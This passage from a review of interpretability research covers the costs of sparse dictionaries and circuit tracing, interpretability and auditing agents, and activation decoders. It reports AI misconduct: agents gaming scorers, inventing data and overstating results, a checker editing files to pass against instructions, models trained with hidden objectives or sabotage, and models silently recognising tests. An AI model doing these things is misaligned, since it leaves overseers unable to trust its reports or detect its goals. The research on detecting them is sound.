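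Labelling takes little compute as well. A 70-billion-parameter explainer uses about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations to process 1,000 tokens. Labelling 5.5 million latents, enough for one SAE per layer of Gemma 2 9B, would take about 0.2% of Gemma's training compute.

These figures omit some costs. The testing prices cover only five snippets per latent, but EleutherAI's sorting test uses 70, which would bring the cost per million latents to about 1,750 dollars with GPT-4o mini and 36,000 dollars with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The explainer's 40 snippets are only 32 tokens long, and Paulo and colleagues expected such short snippets to work badly for latents that depend on longer stretches of text. Describing those latents would mean showing fewer examples or using a much more powerful and expensive explainer. If a latent tracked something across 10,000 tokens, 40 full examples would come to 400,000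 tokens, and a million such labels would cost over 60,000 dollars instead of 200.

The labels are also rough. When Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, they could check each latent on every possible sum, and they found that they had mislabelled several when working from text examples alone. For example, they had labelled one latent as representing sums ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Addition is an unusually clear case, and *Circuit Tracing* argues that telling apart dozens of similar latents to do with refusal will be much harder and may need methods that label latents better than people do.

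### Tracing circuits

Once the transcoder exists, tracing one short prompt takes very little machine time. For each active latent, the software runs one backward pass through the model to find what contributed to that latent. About a hundred latents are active per token, so a 50-token prompt needs about 5,000 passes. On Gemma 2 9B, that is roughly $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations, or about ten seconds on an H100 running at half its peak speed.

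The compute needed to trace every latent grows with the square of the text's length, because both the number of passes and the length of each pass grow with the text. Tracing every latent in an AI agent's 100,000-token transcript would take 4 million times as much compute as the short prompt, or about 4% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B. No one would need to trace them all, because Anthropic's software can start from the output and follow only the most influential latents. Following 5,000 of them in the same transcript would take about five hours on one H100. It is still unknown whether 5,000 latents would be enough to explain what an agent did over 100,000 tokens.

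The human time is much harder to reduce. Even for a short prompt, a full graph can have millions of connections. Automatic pruning removes about 90% of the latents and loses about 20% of the explanation, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of latents and tens of thousands of connections, and a person needs a few hours to make sense of it. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At three hours a prompt, they would spend 12 hours for each prompt they understood. Understanding a thousand prompts would take one person about six years of full-time work.

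One cause of the failures in *Circuit Tracing* is that the method treats attention as fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to one part of the text and not another. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to latents that respond to the text around option B, but didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right. Explaining attention would mean examining pairs of latents at different positions, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents.

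Another cause is the unexplained residual. When a request for malware used scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the model's refusal. This is worrying for safety work because labs most need to understand how models handle strange inputs.

Researchers also do much of the simplifying by hand. They group latents with similar meanings, which is slow and loses information. In one test, Anthropic's team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them. They found none, so anyone studying how the model produces that word would first have to group several latents. Larger transcoders made this problem worse because their latents were more specific.

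Later work has mostly reduced computing time. By late 2025, open-source software could trace circuits in small models on Google Colab, a browser-based service for running code. McDougall and colleagues found that giving transcoders a direct path for the linear part of an MLP's computation produced graphs in which fewer latents accounted for the same share of the influence on the output. People should be able to read those graphs somewhat faster, but large savings in reading time would require AI agents that can read the graphs.

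### The share a lab would need

Partial coverage of Gemma 2 9B takes about 0.7% of the model's training compute, with less than 0.1% for activations, 0.45% for one 131,000-latent SAE per layer, and 0.2% for labels. Using a cross-layer transcoder instead of the SAEs raises the total to nearly 2%. Gemma Scope's share was higher, at 15%, because it was a research resource with many variants of each SAE. A lab that already knew which variant it wanted could use much less. All of these shares are below the 20% of its compute that OpenAI promised its superalignment team in 2023.

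Anthropic said in 2024 that a full set of features for Claude 3 Sonnet would be "cost-prohibitive". Whether it would be depends mainly on how many concepts the model holds. The estimates below are for Gemma 2 9B and assume that each layer needs its own dictionary, that software gives the full sixfold saving, and that each latent needs 1,250 tokens of text, the ratio Koriagin and colleagues found.

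| Latents needed per layer | Dictionary training for one layer | Dictionary training for all 42 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.2% of training compute | 9% |
| 100 million | 21% | 9 times training compute |
| 1 billion | 21 times training compute | 900 times |

Ten times as many latents take 100 times as much compute, so an error in the number of latents matters far more than an error in any other assumption. Amodei's guess of a billion concepts or more, even for a small model, seems high for this 9-billion-parameter model. At the estimated 2 bits of stored knowledge per parameter, it would have only 18 bits for each of a billion concepts, about as much as two characters of ordinary text. A billion latents would also need about 7 trillion weights per layer, about 800 times as many as the whole model has.

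The assumption about text may make the table's figures too low, while the assumption about overlap may make them too high. Gemma Scope's million-latent SAEs were trained on about 16,000 tokens per latent, and at that rate every figure in the table would be about 13 times higher. But neighbouring layers share much of their content, so a lab might not need 42 separate dictionaries. Labelling 10 million latents in every layer would add about 14% of the model's training compute, which is more than the dictionaries would take. Labelling a billion latents per layer would add about 14 times the model's training compute, which is small compared with the compute needed for the dictionaries.

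A lab doesn't have to train SAEs from scratch for every version of a model. McDougall and colleagues made SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by starting from those for the base models and training them a little further on chat data. Earlier work at DeepMind had found that most latents carry over from base models to chat models. A developer that updates a model several times between pretraining runs could spread the cost of one large SAE over those versions.

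## AI agents that run interpretability investigations

Researchers have begun using AI agents for the slow, manual steps of an interpretability investigation, such as reading a circuit graph and deciding what to test next. These interpretability agents plan experiments on a subject model, run them and report conclusions.

The bootstrapping argument assumes that models get better at interpretability investigations as they become more capable in general. But a model could get much better at writing code for experiments without getting better at judging whether the results support a conclusion.

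### From question to report

MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* describes an early agent that imitates the way a scientist experiments. It worked only through text. Its successor, MAIA, can also handle images. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built MAIA by giving GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, a set of software tools for experimenting on image-recognition networks. An investigation goes roughly like this:

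1. A person asks a question, such as what makes one particular neuron respond.
2. MAIA often begins by fetching the 15 images from a standard collection that activate the neuron most strongly.
3. It forms a hypothesis and writes a short program to test it. The program can generate new images or edit old ones, for example by adding antelope horns to a picture of a horse.
4. The program returns the neuron's activation on each image and highlights the part of the image that caused it.
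5. MAIA revises its hypothesis and tests again. It can also show the images to a fresh copy of GPT-4V that knows nothing about the earlier experiments, which limits confirmation bias.
6. When the evidence seems sufficient, it writes a description of the neuron and a short label.

To test MAIA's labels, Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons with behaviour they had chosen. Some responded to one thing only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the true description beside two candidate labels and picked the closer one. They preferred MAIA's label to a human expert's 53% of the time, which is close to a tie, although the experts had labelled only a quarter of the neurons. The judges preferred MAIA's labels 73% of the time, and the experts' labels 83% of the time, to those of an older system that labels neurons without running experiments.

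MAIA's findings also helped make an image classifier more accurate. One network had learned to recognise four breeds of dog partly by their backgrounds, and it got only 73% of images right when the backgrounds changed. MAIA examined 50 of the network's neurons and chose 22 that seemed to respond to the dog itself. A classifier using only those 22 neurons got 84% right, compared with 76% for 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method. But the statistical method got 87% right when it could learn from a small set of images with balanced backgrounds.

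MAIA still needed a person to steer it. It drew conclusions from too few examples and sometimes showed confirmation bias. Its labels also improved when the researchers gave it a better image generator, so its tools were part of what limited it. MAIA ran on GPT-4V, which is now an old model, and it is unclear how many of these problems remain with newer ones.

### Finding one latent among 131,072

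In September 2026, Tan, He and colleagues tested ten recent agents in *SAEScientist-Bench*. Each agent received the name of a concept, such as Portuguese text, and had to find the latent that best represents it among the 131,072 in a Gemma Scope SAE. The subject model was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The 20 concepts included languages, tax filings, job postings and reports of clinical symptoms.

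An agent could enter up to 64 of its own texts at a time, then either retrieve the latents that fired most strongly on them or test latents it had already chosen. It could repeat this any number of times before submitting one latent. Tan and colleagues then scored that latent with three measures on texts and prompts the agent had never seen.

Rank compares how prominent the agent's latent is with how prominent an expert's choice is:

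$$\text{rank score} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{exp}}}{r_{\text{agent}} + r_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $r$ is the latent's average position when all 131,072 latents are sorted by how strongly they fire on texts that express the concept. An agent that matches the expert scores 100.

Selectivity is $100 \times (2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$, where AUROC is the chance that a text expressing the concept activates the latent more strongly than one that doesn't. Texts that don't express the concept include near misses, such as English sentences about Portuguese.

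Steering tests whether a latent causally affects the model's output. Tan and colleagues added the latent's direction to the model's activations while it generated text, and an AI judge rated how strongly the output expressed the concept, from 0 to 4. The score is the steered output's rating minus the higher of two baseline ratings, one for ordinary output and one for output steered with a random direction, as a percentage of the 4-point maximum.

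| | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 |
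| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The top three agents are too close to rank, because scores typically varied by one to three points between repeated runs. All ten score well below the expert reference overall. On selectivity the best agent comes close, but its score of 92.91 means that its chosen latent still ranks a text and a near miss in the wrong order roughly 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the expert's choice.

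The gap in steering is much larger, 31.47 against 57.75, but some of it comes from the test's design. Agents could measure activations during their search but could not steer the model, so they had to guess which latents would have strong effects. Some of the reference latents came from public lists of latents for steering, which people had presumably chosen for their effects. The result still shows that a latent can detect a concept well but give little control over it.

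A reasonable answer can also get a low rank score. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a latent that separated Portuguese from everything else perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the expert's latent (88.8 against 85.0). But the chosen latent fired weakly, and its average position was about 49 times further down the list, so its rank score was 4 and its overall score was 64 instead of about 95.

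Other low scores came from plain mistakes. Claude Opus 5 also worked on Portuguese and wrote sensible test texts, with the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English. It then submitted a latent that fired more strongly on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2 tested its candidate latent for clinical symptoms on a medical history that mentioned none. The latent fired at 70.25, which GLM-5.2 dismissed as negligible in its report.

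In both cases the agent ran the right experiment but misread the result. Agents could also read results correctly. When Claude Opus 5 was looking for a latent about cats, it found one that fired on sentences about cats but more strongly on "Copycat killer", and also on "Catalytic converter". It concluded that the latent detected the letters "cat" and rejected it.

Agents that searched more didn't reliably do better. Kimi K3 had the highest overall score, and it wrote about 39 test texts per investigation and tested 32 candidate latents. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 115 texts, and Claude Opus 5 compared about 80 candidates. Claude Sonnet 5 often came across the expert's latent early but moved on without testing it.

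### What the correlation with general capability shows

Tan and colleagues compared their overall scores with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used measure of general capability, and found a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is the most direct evidence so far that general capability translates into interpretive skill, and it gives the bootstrapping argument limited support.

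The estimate is rough because it rests on ten agents at most, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.95. A rank correlation also reflects only the order of the agents, not how much skill each step up in capability brings. The scores also depend on the software around the model, and two of the OpenAI models ran in a different coding tool from the other eight agents.

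The larger limitation of *SAEScientist-Bench* is that every agent studied the same model, Gemma 2 9B, which is far smaller than the agents themselves. Whether explanations hold up from one generation to the next depends on $g - l$, the gain from a better explainer minus the loss from a harder subject. *SAEScientist-Bench* provides evidence about $g$ but not about $l$. Researchers could measure $l$ fairly easily by running the same agents on the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, which cover models of five sizes, though even those models are much less capable than the agents.

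The task is also narrower than investigating an unfamiliar model, because someone else had trained the dictionary and named the concept. The agent only had to find that concept in the dictionary. The harder job for safety work is to notice a concept nobody asked about. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando have built an agent that moves in that direction by writing sets of prompts, grouping the resulting activations by similarity and looking for latents that distinguish the groups.

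### When agreement with experts misleads

Researchers usually test an agent on a more open-ended task by having it repeat published research and comparing its conclusions with those of the original researchers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) did this for six circuits that people had already analysed, in models ranging from GPT-2 Small to Llama 7B. The best known is the one GPT-2 uses to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

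The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, started with a list of the components in each circuit and had to work out what each one does. It could see which words an attention head attends to and what a component contributes to the prediction, and it could replace a component's output with its output on a different prompt. In each round, it proposed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It ran about 14 experiments per component, and Claude then grouped components with similar roles. Finally, GPT-5 judged whether the explanations matched the published ones.

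The agent did fairly well, but so did Claude when it received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanations in a single pass. Greater autonomy did not consistently improve performance, and Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the comparison.

- The published answers can be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, as attending to the previous token. Across 150 texts, the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that said so would lose marks.
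- The agent may remember the answer. When Haklay and colleagues simply asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit, it listed the individual heads and their functions without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the paper.
- The agent may guess. Claude could propose something close to the published algorithm for another circuit from the nature of the task alone.
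- The score ignores the process. The agent invented new prompts to test whether its hypotheses generalised, which the single-pass version couldn't do, but it got no credit for this.

It was hard to tell from the transcripts whether Claude was relying on memory. It never mentioned recognising the circuit, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes. To measure its reliance on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of noise into the experimental results. Accuracy barely changed until the mixture was about 70% noise, then fell sharply. So Claude was using the experimental results, although memory may have helped it cope with so much noise.

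Replication tests could therefore make agents look better or worse than they are. Agents remembering published analyses is the more serious distortion when judging whether they can keep pace with new frontier models, because nobody has yet published analyses of those models.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They used this to score each grouping from −1 to 1 on how well it puts similar heads together. The published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random ones scored −0.18 or lower. On this measure, the agent found some real structure but less than people had. The test covers only which heads belong together, so an agent could group them correctly and still describe their job wrongly.

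### Scores that penalise careful work

In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne examined 50 latent labels from the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues and found that 38% were too broad, too narrow, wrong or hard to read. To write better labels, they built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could test its hypotheses on new examples, look for counterexamples and steer the model being studied.

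On 27 latents in Gemma 2 2B, the agent's labels scored 81.6% on the pipeline's own tests, the ordinary labels scored 83.8%, and labels from human interpretability experts with a full set of tools scored 67.6%. For one latent, the ordinary label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on one of the tests, while the expert's label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the experts' labels were better because they described weak activations as well as strong ones, and that the extra detail made the AI scorer less accurate.

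Their agent learned to tailor its descriptions to the scorer. In one investigation it tried 45 rewordings in a row for a two-point gain, without running another experiment. It also rarely used its steering tool, because the tests give no credit for describing a latent's effect on the output. By contrast, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, who judged descriptions on several measures at once, found that their agent did better than a single pass. Whether extra experiments appear to help seems to depend a good deal on whether the score measures what they add.

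The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent. At that rate, labelling the 12 million live latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would cost between $4.7 million and $20 million, compared with $2,400 for the ordinary pipeline. A lab could afford to use agents on the latents it has reason to care about, but probably not on all of them.

### An agent that improves another agent

Pfau argued that AI can automate interpretability research wherever a program can check progress. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried this idea on a small scale in *Pando*. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to hidden rules that each depend on one to four of the ten facts in the input. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none.

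An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict 90 more. When models explained themselves truthfully, just reading the explanation gave 81.8% accuracy, higher than any tool that examined the model's internals. When models gave no explanation, the investigator predicted 75.0% correctly from the decisions alone. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer, raised this to 79.7%. SAE latents and circuit tracing made no reliable difference.

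Zhong and colleagues think most tools failed because they showed which facts the model represented, and a model represents all ten facts whether or not it uses them. To predict a decision, the investigator needs to know which facts the decision depends on, and relevance patching is better at showing that.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then tried to build a better investigator. It ran for about 25.5 hours and tested 78 versions, with little human input beyond keeping it running. The AI services it used cost about $600. The best version was 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than the investigator with relevance patching, a gain mostly within the margin of error. Its F1 score for naming the facts the rule depends on was 3 to 5 points higher. These gains largely carried over to kinds of decision that Claude Code hadn't worked on.

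Claude Code reached its result by combining relevance patching with better prompts and a program that proposed candidate rules. It discarded more than 45 attempts, including several with SAE latents and attention weights, and found no new source of information about the model. Each version took about 20 minutes and cost about $8, so this was a cheap way to learn that the obvious improvements help only a little, even combined. But one day's search by one agent is weak evidence about whether agents can invent new methods.

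### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Pando* the investigator knows what kind of rule to look for, but in an alignment audit the auditor has to find out whether a model has an undesirable goal without knowing what it might be. Anthropic built a model for practising such audits.

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate a response. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes how researchers taught a model about a list of such mistakes and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited the others, so it had apparently learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

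In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* described an agent given the same puzzle. The agent could chat with the model, look at its SAE latents and search its training data by meaning. In one run, it used the interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model. This odd habit was only a clue to the model's objective, which the agent still had to work out.

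Working alone under realistic conditions, the agent succeeded 13% of the time. It tended to stick to an early idea. When researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts at that 13% rate would include at least one success 43% of the time, so the parallel agents helped about as much as a few extra tries would, provided that someone could recognise the right answer.

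Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the training-data search were both key to success, but outside auditors rarely have a model's training data. In this test, researchers had also taught the model about the flaws that define its objective, so the training data contained evidence for a search to find. If a model picked up a bad objective through trial and error, its training data might contain no such evidence. Anthropic had also used this puzzle while developing the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

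Anthropic tested two other agents at the same time. One writes tests for a given behaviour, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but to do so it had to produce many transcripts for a person to read.

In *AuditBench*, a later, harder and much broader benchmark, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret political loyalty, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to confess. They ran an agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, none of which searched the training data. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's final guesses, up to ten, was right.

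With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this to just over 50% without looking inside the model. They had a second AI model write a large variety of prompts and gave the agent all the responses. Tools that read the model's internals, the best of which was an activation decoder, helped less on average and mainly with the easier models. They were sometimes decisive, though. The agent never discovered through conversation that one kind of model opposed AI regulation, but when given a list of active SAE latents, it noticed several about AI governance and knew to investigate that topic.

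Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without an agent and checked whether its output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Often it did, but the agent still failed. Agents used good tools only five or ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. They also followed false leads and sometimes mistook the hidden behaviour for a harmless quirk. Better interpretability tools won't help much with audits if agents can't recognise the hidden behaviour in the tools' output.

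Auditing agents still do better with human help. In a January 2026 test, Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of two innocent models. Random guessing would get all five right about one time in 32. The three models made no special effort to avoid detection, so a model that did could be much harder to catch.

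### Who checks the reports

Agents are good at the parts of an investigation that benefit from volume and breadth, such as proposing several explanations, writing contrasting examples and running many variations. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, which draws on experience at a company where everyone uses AI tools daily, notes that several agents can work on the same open question at once, and that if they reach the same answer, that is a replication. Agents also know something about every field. A machine-learning specialist might not notice that a model trained on DNA treats TAA, TAG and TGA differently, while an agent would recognise them at once as the codes that mark where a protein ends.

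The weak point is judging results. Software can be checked with tests, but there is no comparable test for whether an agent's conclusion is sound or whether it should stop and accept a negative result. Goodfire found that its agents leaned towards optimism. Some made up data when they couldn't get the real thing. Others described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", or accepted a perfect result that came from a bug. Goodfire uses other agents as critics to catch these errors and expects better models to make fewer of them, but it still considers human checking the main bottleneck.

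Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tried to automate the checking of interpretability research. Their system, MechEvalAgent, is an agent that runs on Claude Code. It reads a project's report, reruns the code and tests whether the findings extend to a new model or new data. They applied it to 30 projects, 20 produced by agents and 10 by people.

Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility problem, and 80% had a mismatch between their claims and their evidence. Many of the reproducibility problems came from missing packages and similar minor problems, but some of the mismatches were serious. One agent, asked to explain the Mary and John circuit, concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its account, although the circuit it had found retained −4.2% of the model's performance. The negative score means that the circuit slightly favoured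 the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published result. Another agent claimed that a circuit was important, although removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.

MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checks. It caught 67 of the 87 problems the experts found and 51 more that they had missed. Human reviewers took 2.2 hours per project on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes for projects by agents and about an hour for those by people. A version that could read the code but not run it agreed with the experts far less often.

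The comparison somewhat favors MechEvalAgent. MechEvalAgent ran three times on each project and reported a problem if any run found one, while a single expert examined each project once. The experts were also members of the research team. MechEvalAgent also has some of the faults it is meant to detect. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files so that they would pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions mostly stopped this behavior.

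Whether checking is now the slow step depends on the kind of result. In *Pando*, a program scored each of the 78 versions, so nobody had to read them. If each had been an open-ended finding that took a person 2.2 hours to verify, checking one day of the agent's work would have taken more than four working weeks. MechEvalAgent could do it in about 39 hours, or much faster with several copies in parallel, but in its trial it missed nearly a quarter of the problems that people found.

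For open-ended findings, human checking limits how much interpretability agents can contribute, and automated checkers only partly relieve it. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about this work, argues that automation won't advance the field unless evaluation is at least partly automatic, but that nobody yet has good tools for evaluating the evaluators. Researchers could borrow a method from alignment audits by planting known errors in research reports and counting how many a checker finds. The human work would then grow with the number of kinds of error instead of the number of reports, but the test would not cover kinds of error that nobody had thought to plant.

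## Models trained to put activations into words

Interpretability agents usually study a subject model's activations through a dictionary that someone else has trained and labelled. An activation decoder is a language model that puts activations into words without a dictionary. Researchers usually build the decoder from a copy of the subject model, so every new model can have a decoder as large and capable as itself. If these decoders stay accurate as models grow, interpretation should keep pace almost automatically.

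### Asking questions about an activation

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced the approach in 2024 with a task they called LatentQA. They used conversations in which a system prompt (instructions a model receives before a conversation) told the assistant to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. They fed activations from those conversations into a decoder in place of ordinary tokens and trained it to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour, using the system prompt as the source of the right answers.

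In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, turned LatentQA into a general-purpose tool. An activation oracle works like this:

1. Researchers run the subject model on some text and save one or more activations $v_i$ from a chosen layer.
2. They write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, one placeholder token per activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
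3. After the oracle's second layer, they add each saved activation to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder, scaled to the same length:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

4. The oracle processes the rest of the prompt as usual and writes an answer.

LatentQA replaced the decoder's activation instead of adding to it, but Karvonen, Chua and colleagues found that this made activations grow too large during training. They also used a more varied set of about a million training questions. Some were LatentQA's questions about system prompts, and others were yes-or-no questions adapted from seven classification datasets. The rest, which researchers can generate from any text, asked the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the passage the activations came from. Training the oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 H100 GPU-hours.

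They tested the oracles on models trained to withhold information. One group of models had learned to play Taboo, giving hints about a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle also matched or beat the best method that only prompts the model. The oracles had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, so they had generalised well beyond their training questions. The oracle trained on all three kinds of question did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test.

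An oracle can also succeed through text inversion, working out from the activations what the subject model was reading and answering from that text. To rule this out, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, then showed them only a name. The oracle had to answer questions such as what the person's favourite food was. It was right about 14% of the time for open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for an untrained decoder on the open models. These scores are low, but the text didn't contain the answers, so the oracle must have read some of them from the activations.

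An oracle hasn't learned to express uncertainty, so it often answers even when it is guessing. Its answers also depend on how a question is worded. Anthropic researchers who trained their own oracles found that rephrasing a question could shift scores by about 10%.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle answers only the questions someone thinks to ask, and it is trained only on questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al.), published by Anthropic in May 2026, introduced a method that avoids both limits. Like a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few paragraphs of English instead of a list of active latents.

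An NLA has two parts. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Researchers train them as follows:

1. They copy the subject model twice. The verbalizer is a full copy whose prompt has a slot for the activation. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
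2. They give both parts a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads short pieces of text and lists the four or five features that a language model would probably be using to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 0.3 to 0.4.
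3. They train the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. For each activation, it writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each. The smaller the error, the higher the verbalizer's reward.
4. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions to make its error smaller.

Both parts are therefore minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{reconstructor}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \text{verbalizer}(h)$$

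where $h$ is the activation and $z$ is a description of it. The FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 in Anthropic's NLAs.

This objective doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE went up. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from the initial writing style prevent this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

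An NLA has no dictionary that must grow as the subject model learns more concepts, so in the growth model, the work required no longer depends on the number of items. But each description is only about 500 tokens long. If a larger model encodes more information in each activation, a description of that length has to omit more, so growing complexity would lower the FVE.

### What the descriptions revealed

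An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user's first language as Russian well before it wrote any Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

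The researchers also edited a description to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. Partway through writing a rhyming couplet, Opus 4.6 seemed to be planning to end the line on "rabbit". They changed the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt activations from the old and new descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model ended the line with a rhyme that fitted the edit.

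The most safety-relevant use in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) was detecting when a model recognises a test without saying so. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and checked whether any mentioned being tested. This flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. It flagged 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% of real conversations. The researchers couldn't check these rates against the truth, because nobody can observe what the model believes. But the rates rose when the researchers steered the model towards thinking it was in a test and fell when they steered it away. The rates also tended to fall when the prompts were more realistic.

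NLAs also helped audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic made as a test model and that exploits reward models. Agents with an NLA found its hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time without the training data that the earlier auditing agent had searched. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs trained on ordinary text didn't help. They had latents for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive that connected the quirks.

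This is the best evidence that decoders can find something nobody asked about, but two choices made the test easier. The researchers made the NLA from the test model, as a developer would with its own model, so the NLA started with whatever that model had learned about reward models. They also took activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located the relevant feature. NLAs trained at two-thirds depth often mentioned specific quirks but never the motive behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

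### False claims and larger models

NLA descriptions often contain details that aren't in the text. One description of a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than specific claims, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than one-off claims, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for recurring themes. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even though removing a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one.

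These errors are easy to catch by comparing the description with the text, but an invented claim about a model's reasoning is much harder to catch. A decoder may also be unable to put some things into words at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model may be unable to name the trigger of its own backdoor even when other methods can detect it.

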